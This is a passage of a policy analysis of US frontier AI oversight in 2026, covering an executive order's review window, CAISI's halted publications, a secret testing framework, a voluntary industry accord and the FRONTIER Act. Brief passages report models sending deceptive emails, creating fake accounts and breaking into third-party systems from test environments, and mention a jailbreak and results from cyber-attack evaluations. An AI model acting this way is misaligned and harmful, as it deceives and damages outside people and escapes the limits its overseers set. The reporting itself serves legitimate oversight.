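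**Clause (a)** sets out how the government decides which models count. The agencies must build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, to measure what models can do in cyberspace. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which the director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the secrecy a mistake because most researchers could not know whether their own model had crossed the threshold.

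In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks said the order would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to minor upgrades such as Anthropic's move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Clause (a) contains no such limit. If the NSA set a fixed threshold around Mythos's level, every later model above it would count, including minor upgrades. Sacks's reading would hold only if the NSA kept raising the threshold as models improved.

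Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework for developers, which has three parts. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. The clause sets no deadline for an answer.

Second, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The public gets the model after those partners. If the partners had it for six weeks, the public would get it about ten weeks after the government did. Many reports wrongly count the 30 days back from public release, including Fortune (2026), which describes a review of up to a month. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* makes the same mistake about the 90 days in the draft.

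The sequence of release also affects other testers. A technology industry source asked Axios whether a company that had shared a model with Washington could still give it to allied governments for their own safety tests before release. The final text does not settle this. If allies count as "other trusted partners", UK AISI might have to wait until the American window closes.

Third, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. That gives officials some power over which companies get an early chance to fix their software, and Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that they could use it to favor some companies over others.

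**Clause (c)** bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, or a president from signing another order under a different legal power. Sacks therefore claimed too much when he said that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the whole unsigned draft. Clause (c), the NSA's role and the phrase "other trusted partners" are the same in the draft and the signed order. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The signed order shortened the window from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult, above the director of NIST, who was already on it.

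### What a review window costs a developer

The pace of model releases helps explain the argument over days. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead on that index, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

Suppose that Northlight, the invented developer from earlier, finishes a model that would lead the index for 49 days, until a rival releases a better one. Northlight plans to release its model at once, and any government review delays the release by the full length of the window.

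| Review window | If only Northlight waits | If every developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | It leads for 35 days | It leads for 49 days, starting 14 days later |
| 30 days | It leads for 19 days | It leads for 49 days, starting 30 days later |
| 90 days | It never leads: the rival's model comes out 41 days earlier | It leads for 49 days, starting 90 days later |

If Northlight alone waits, it loses about 29% of its seven-week lead with a 14-day window, 61% with a 30-day window and all of it with a 90-day window. If every company waits, they all release later but in the same order, and Northlight keeps its lead. A long voluntary window therefore puts the companies that cooperate at a disadvantage, because a rival can decline to wait and overtake them. A compulsory window of the same length would remove that problem, though customers would still get each model later.

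The example probably exaggerates the delay, because developers don't usually release a model the day they finish training it. If Northlight was going to spend 30 days on its own final tests anyway, and the government could review the model at the same time, a 30-day review wouldn't delay the release. A 90-day review would still delay it by 60 days, which is longer than Northlight's lead. This may be what Sacks meant when he called the shorter window a "game changer" that let companies comply without delaying releases, as MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports.

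Finished models may not usually be ready 30 days before release. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the American and British institutes tested in 2024 was dated 12 days before its launch. On that timetable, a full 30 days with the final version would have delayed the launch by 18 days. Section 3 doesn't require that the government get the final version, so a developer could avoid the delay by handing over an earlier one, at the risk of the problems testers had with o1.

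For the seven-week figure, Epoch AI counts any rise in the index as a change of leader, even one so small that it could be noise. Leading the index also isn't the same as winning customers.

Trump's worry about China had some basis for a 90-day delay, but much less for a 30-day one. If every American developer waited and no Chinese developer did, the gap between them would shrink. Epoch AI's table suggests the gap was roughly six months: Qwen3.7-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026, scored 153.2, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. A 90-day delay to every leading American model might therefore have cut the lead in released models to about three months, and a 30-day delay to about five. These scores have wide margins of error and measure general ability, not hacking. Delaying a release also need not slow research, since the developer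 can still use the model to build the next one.

A long review window also burdens the testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch when companies released six models. If all six had been covered and each had needed the full 90 days, the government would have been testing about six models at a time, compared with about two if reviews took 30 days.

### How much the industry won

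Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that the abilities of models like Mythos mattered more than anything the opponents of regulation could do.

Cooksey is mostly right if we compare the signed order with the draft of 21 May. The order was delayed by 12 days and kept nearly everything that had worried Sacks. It also kept the Treasury's leading role, which one industry source had questioned.

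But the May draft was already far from what Bannon and his allies wanted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who says Sacks secured the 30-day window, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models. Only the 30-day window was new in June, because the May draft was already voluntary and limited to covered frontier models. Axios also reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing. The May draft contained the same clause, so if they secured it, they did so before the cancelled signing.

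The retreat from compulsory review in early May was therefore a bigger concession than anything after 21 May. Companies had plenty of input during those weeks, and many probably welcomed the result. But the published accounts contain no company request that led to the retreat, so the evidence falls short of the standard for showing that companies caused it.

The evidence on the window is better. Industry officials asked for 14 days, and Sacks separately asked for a shorter period, before the window was cut from 90 days. The final number was not 14, which suggests a compromise. No other explanation for the cut stands out in the reporting, although some officials may have decided for themselves that 90 days was impractical.

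The cut's effect on testing is harder to judge. Thirty days contains about 21 working days, just enough for the longest level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but 30 days is a ceiling, so a developer can offer less. The government also wanted the time for repairs. Officials might find a dangerous capability in three weeks and then need months to protect the hospitals and banks it threatened. The lost 60 days could matter a good deal for that work.

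Mythos best explains why there was an order at all, and why Wiles and Bessent could revive it so soon after Trump dropped it. But despite alarm over the model, the drafters did not decide what should happen after a bad test result. On 20 May, the day before Sacks made his call, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that they were putting that question off. The signed order also left it open. Agencies could spend 30 days with a model and conclude that it was too dangerous to release, but section 3 gave them no power to stop the developer from releasing it.

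## How the US testing centre stopped publishing, and the unpublished framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409 assigned its testing scheme to other agencies and left out CAISI, which had been testing frontier models for nearly two years. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In August the administration finished the new scheme's rules and decided not to publish them.

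### CAISI's work before June 2026

In early May 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those CAISI already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes less visible work, such as guidance on the statistics of model testing, a study of how to monitor AI systems already in use, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate models that federal agencies might buy.

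The public saw very few of CAISI's more than 40 assessments. The only model evaluations identified on the list from Trump's second term cover models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without the company's permission and owed it no confidentiality.

On 1 May, CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had tested in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI found that it was closer to GPT-5, a model eight months older, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable OpenAI model, in five of seven tests.

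The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions the report's claim that the gap between the two countries was widening. An index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding fairly steady. The Decoder also suspects that CAISI had a political agenda, which is possible, since the administration had assigned it to assess foreign AI. But the report's estimate of eight months is not far from the roughly six months that Epoch AI's figures gave for Alibaba's best model.

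### The instruction to stop publishing

The Journal's story appeared on 9 June and relied on unnamed sources. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the executive order into effect. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

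The reported reason was officials' growing worry that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. An attacker could use a report that ranks models by hacking ability to choose one, and might learn from a detailed report what supporting software the model needs. These risks are a good reason to edit reports but a weaker reason to withhold every report, because CAISI could have published scores without the methods, or left out a whole subject, as UK AISI did with its biology findings in 2024.

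Rivalry inside the government may also have played a part. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Officials building a new testing process might not want CAISI to publish its own findings. The reporting does not show how much rivalry mattered compared with security.

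There is little sign that companies asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened the week before. American developers also had little to gain from the halt, because CAISI's recent public evaluations had covered a Chinese competitor and mostly made American models look good. A developer might still have feared that CAISI would one day publish something embarrassing about its own models, but having a motive doesn't show that any developer asked for the halt.

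Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also objected to the halt. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the order's security aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued for publishing partly because of competition with China. He said CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown American businesses the security flaws in its models, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. Budd cited the Journal as his source for the halt, so his letter doesn't independently confirm who ordered it.

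### What came out afterwards

CAISI did publish at least one more evaluation. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is dated 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the two main tests that the two institutes gave Kimi K3. The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser. A model is scored on how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. At the highest level, the attacker can run any code on the target machine.

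The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (another Chinese open-weight model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the highest level, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
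| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. This shows that the model can carry out the attack, at least in a simulation with no active defenders. Ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but Kimi K3 helped with the attacks even with its safeguards on. A criminal who couldn't get past an American model's safeguards might therefore find the weaker Chinese model more useful.

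This report is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which said on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had started in August to ask why. The two accounts can both be right if the Kimi K3 report was an exception, or if CAISI stopped completely only after July. An exception would make sense because Kimi K3's weights were public, so others could run similar tests, and UK AISI could presumably have published the findings without its American partner. The results also suited an administration that wanted to show the United States ahead of China. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes the top American models in the comparison as unnamed, so the report revealed little about any one American company's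 product.

If the pause was meant to last only while the government set up the new scheme, it should have ended around the start of August, when the administration said the voluntary framework was complete. The AP found the pause still in place three months later.

UK AISI continued to publish findings that were probably unwelcome to American companies. In August, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the incidents also exposed a weakness in its own testing. The report suggests that an institute can publish such findings without giving attackers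 instructions.

### Three directors in seven months

CAISI's leadership was unsettled during this period. Collin Burns was director for four days in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the departure became public on 20 July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). Fall left six weeks after the reported halt, but the timing alone doesn't show that the halt led to his resignation. The head of NIST then also became acting director of CAISI, and still held both posts in November.

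Burns's removal is hard to classify as industry capture. If officials removed him because of his ties to Anthropic, they may have been trying to limit the company's possible influence, or to punish an opponent, since the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. Either way, CAISI lost a director who knew how frontier models are built.

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Instead, the centre was renamed in the autumn as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also had its new title by 30 September 2026.

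Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could happen. In the weeks before the June order, David Sacks had quickly got a decision changed by phoning the president. A testing centre that answers to the White House is more exposed to that kind of pressure, but it may also be better placed to get an urgent warning heard.

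### The framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it.

The accounts disagree about how much the companies knew at that point. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. The three companies may have commented on an early draft without seeing the final text.

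Officials briefed companies at the White House on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

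Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it. It reportedly covers closed-weight models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national security risk". Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the order, the threshold was supposed to be based on cyber capability. "National security risk" may be a loose description of that threshold, or it may also include other dangers, such as biological weapons.

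Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This should spare testers the trouble they had with the early version of o1, but it makes the review more likely to delay a launch.

Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, where "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most testing schemes do not. However, the order also told officials to write rules against insider risk for the period when the government has a model, so "employees" may mean government employees.

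Joining the framework is voluntary, but developers had already seen what the government could do without one. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor's sources expected the framework to look much like these reviews.

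### Secrecy and the attempts to end it

The order classified the cyber benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast something merely because it was unclassified. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Companies that officials did not brief can't judge the risk of handing over a model. Suppose Northlight was not invited on 4 August. Under the order, it can ask whether Heron counts as a covered model, but it can't read the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property that would apply once the government had Heron. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry expected some companies to stay out for this reason. If they did, the framework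 would miss developers that might have been willing to take part.

Critics with very different views of regulation objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's approach. The Cato Institute (2026), which also favours free markets, objected that the public could not know the evaluation's criteria, participants or trusted partners.

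CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Nobody was required to publish the results of a review, or even to say that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the week before that the company submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Without a published report, outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had found anything dangerous, or whether OpenAI had fixed it.

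In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, to ask for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis of the scheme. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies, including Cairncross's office, to enforce the request, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains.

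The government quickly responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything. The pages confirmed little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in discussions. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but on 30 October Cairncross's office wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information.

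A few days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice-chair of the president's AI task force, promised to set out "in the next week or two" all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he gave no further details. A list of existing laws might not include a voluntary framework.

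Congress may be a better route to the text than the courts. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. From January the chairs will be able to subpoena documents, though the administration could resist.

### Checking a classified test

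Publishing the framework would still leave the benchmark and threshold secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, nobody outside the process can tell. A test that underrated a model's hacking ability would let the developer skip the review altogether.

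Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

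The proposal deals with dependence on companies better than with dependence on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would be checking the work of one of their sponsor's own agencies. They could probably catch technical errors, but they might find it harder to say that the threshold had been set too high for political reasons.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the companies that get a covered model before the public does. The criteria would describe what a partner must do or be able to do, without naming the companies. This seems easy to adopt, because a list of qualifications would not reveal how to hack a power grid. Publishing the criteria would also make it harder for officials to give early access to companies they favour.

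### Who wanted the secrecy and the open-weight exemption

No published account names a company that asked the administration to keep the framework secret. But the secrecy benefited the briefed companies, because they knew rules that their smaller competitors did not. Those companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets out of government documents, but the government can protect trade secrets without hiding the terms on which it does so. Forlini considers two other possible reasons for the secrecy, national security and a wish to avoid input from outside experts. The White House has not publicly explained the decision in detail, so the reason is still unclear.

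More is known about the open-weight exemption. Axios reports that officials and companies discussed open models at the August meetings, and that Nvidia staff took part. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in Washington the week before. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, so it benefits when many companies can run their own models.

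Huang's visit came just before the framework's deadline, so he could have influenced it. But nobody has reported what he asked for, or whether the exemption was already in the draft. By the standard set out earlier, this is evidence of motive and opportunity but not of a request.

It is also unclear whether the exemption helps the companies that make open models. Some people told Nolan it would help lagging companies catch up by subjecting them to less regulation. Others feared customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. Even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

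A simpler explanation for the exemption is that officials may reasonably have decided that including open models would change very little for the moment. They designed the framework around models like Mythos, and in July the best open-weight model was still far below that level in the Kimi K3 tests. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models and would be unlikely to give one to the NSA before release.

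That reasoning will not hold for long. UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading models, so an open model could soon have the abilities that made Mythos alarming. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

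## The White House accord of September 2026 and the proposals for binding federal rules

By late September 2026 the administration had a testing framework that was not public. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a public safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their own models and let outsiders check the monitoring, but the accord has no legal force. Two of the six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already called for mandatory federal rules.

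### What the companies promised

The accord is two pages long, including a signature page, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

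The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company committed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
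2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone above and see that problems get fixed.

Recent incidents prompted the line about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models gained access to third-party systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases.

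The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord commits each company to "partner with" an auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* interprets this as letting companies choose any auditor, with no government licence, and counts that as an advantage. The accord does not specify who pays. Presumably the companies do, as they do for financial audits. But financial auditors work to accounting standards that their clients did not write, and a public regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies.

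The accord has no comparable outside standard. The auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set a single testing method either.

Suppose Northlight chooses a five-day test of each new model as its control against hacking. The auditor confirms that the staff tested Heron for five days and recorded the results correctly. Five days is too short to reveal Heron's hacking ability, but Northlight still passes its audit because the accord does not require the auditor to test the model.

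The board committee receives the auditor's report. The accord does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the government. If the auditor finds a failure, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord sets no deadline or penalty and does not require the company to delay a release.

The Cato Institute mentions one possible way to enforce the promises. Because they are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might punish a company that broke them. This would probably work against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but it would be much harder to show that a company had failed to make its controls "robust". The FTC also answers to the president. In June the Supreme Court upheld Trump's firing of one of its commissioners, so an FTC case against an AI company would depend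 on an administration that wants the industry to police itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Kupor was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had opposed Biden's order.

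The task force reports to Trump and Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on keeping America ahead in AI and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Trump's announcement gave it no power to test models or punish companies.

On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories, and the White House announced a timetable (CNA, 2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

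On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. That might be harmless if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. But because the standards are "internal", six companies may each end up with a different minimum.

### What Amodei and Hassabis proposed

In June, Amodei had proposed something much stricter in a blog post responding to Trump's executive order. He called for mandatory third-party testing, with governments able to block high-risk releases. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list the four dangers he wanted tests to cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself without human help.

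About two weeks later, the government blocked one of Anthropic's releases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily, but he refused because he thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing them. The government then imposed the June export controls, and Anthropic cut off public access worldwide because it could not identify foreign users in real time.

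Amodei had proposed a process based on testing, and this decision had no published standard behind it, so his refusal did not clearly contradict his proposal. Officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The government lifted the controls fully on 30 June. The episode shows how hard it would be to agree on what counts as a failed test, even with a company that accepts the government's right to stop a release.

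In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By mid-September they were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Musk suggested that companies test each other's models, including those of three or four leading Chinese developers.

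### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit and a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Its power comes from the law.

- Membership: Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA.
- Funding: Member firms pay for it through annual charges based on their revenue, fees on trades, and fees for registering staff. It receives no tax money.
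- Rules: FINRA drafts its own rules, but most changes need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, after a period for public comment.
- Supervision: The SEC inspects FINRA and can discipline it. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows this arrangement well.
- Punishment: FINRA can demand records from members, fine or suspend them, and expel a firm or bar a person from the business. Anyone it punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

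Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because membership is compulsory, so a broker it expels generally can't go on serving the public. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could still release its model.

SEC supervision also helps protect FINRA in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could block releases would probably face similar lawsuits, and would need a government agency with enough expertise to review its decisions.

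The industry body that the companies discussed would by itself resemble FINRA only in being private. To work like FINRA, it would also need a law requiring developers to join and an agency to supervise it. Musk's plan has neither, and it would also let companies see their rivals' unreleased products. Amodei's plan would make testing compulsory and let the government act on the results. Its testing requirement goes further than FINRA, which mostly polices how brokers behave and does not test every product before they can sell it.

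### The FRONTIER Act

The bill closest to this model is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that the pair released in June. That draft would have required outside audits of the largest developers twice a year.

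The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ training operations, and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The table lists the act's limits and duties.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a safety report by the time it releases a new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
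| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough |

Like the accord's audit, the annual audit checks whether a company follows its own plan. But the auditor must be independent, so neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must also publish a redacted report.

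The licensed verifier judges whether a company's tests are adequate, which the accord's auditor does not have to do. It could conclude, for example, that Northlight's five-day hacking test is too short. It can see unredacted records and interview staff, and its remit includes models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it reports to the company and to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't soften the findings before the government sees them.

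The standard is loose. A verifier judges whether safeguards are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the verifier estimates a 1% chance that Heron will help cause a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. If Heron's expected benefits are worth $5 billion, it passes on a simple reading of the bill. Many people would still object to a 1% chance of a disaster that size, especially if Northlight collected much of the benefit and the public bore the risk. Commerce could tighten the standard through its rules on how verifiers work.

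The bill also does not require a verifier to approve a model before its release. The developer must assess each model for dangerous capabilities and publish its findings, but it could release a model between two of the verifier's reports. A verifier that finds its earlier approval no longer holds must report this within seven days, and Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time.

After a bad report, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. It faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses access or does not reply. The bill has no clear penalty for a company that replies on time but declines to make the changes, though it tells Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more power at this early stage.

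Under the strongest provision, a verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal requires a new finding. Violations can cost $10 million a day.

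One clause would weaken the bill over time by letting the under secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a more efficient training method took Heron below the compute threshold, Commerce could not bring it back under the bill's rules without a new law.

| | FINRA | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is taking part compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |
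| Who examines the company? | FINRA staff | An auditor the company chooses | A licensed verifier the company chooses |
| Who pays? | Members, through fees | Not stated; the company hires the auditor | The company |
| Who sets the standard? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The companies | Congress and the Commerce Department |
| Who supervises the examiner? | The SEC | Nobody named | The Commerce Department, which can revoke its licence |
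| What can follow a failure? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A duty to fix the problem, with no penalty | Fines for breaking procedural duties; suspension of the model if catastrophe is imminent |

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose among verifiers, and a verifier may want to please the developer to keep the contract. Brokers can't choose a more lenient examiner in this way, because FINRA's members all pay into one body. To counter this problem, the bill lets the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be unsafe. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters, so the licence is the main thing they could lose.

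### Critics and progress in Congress

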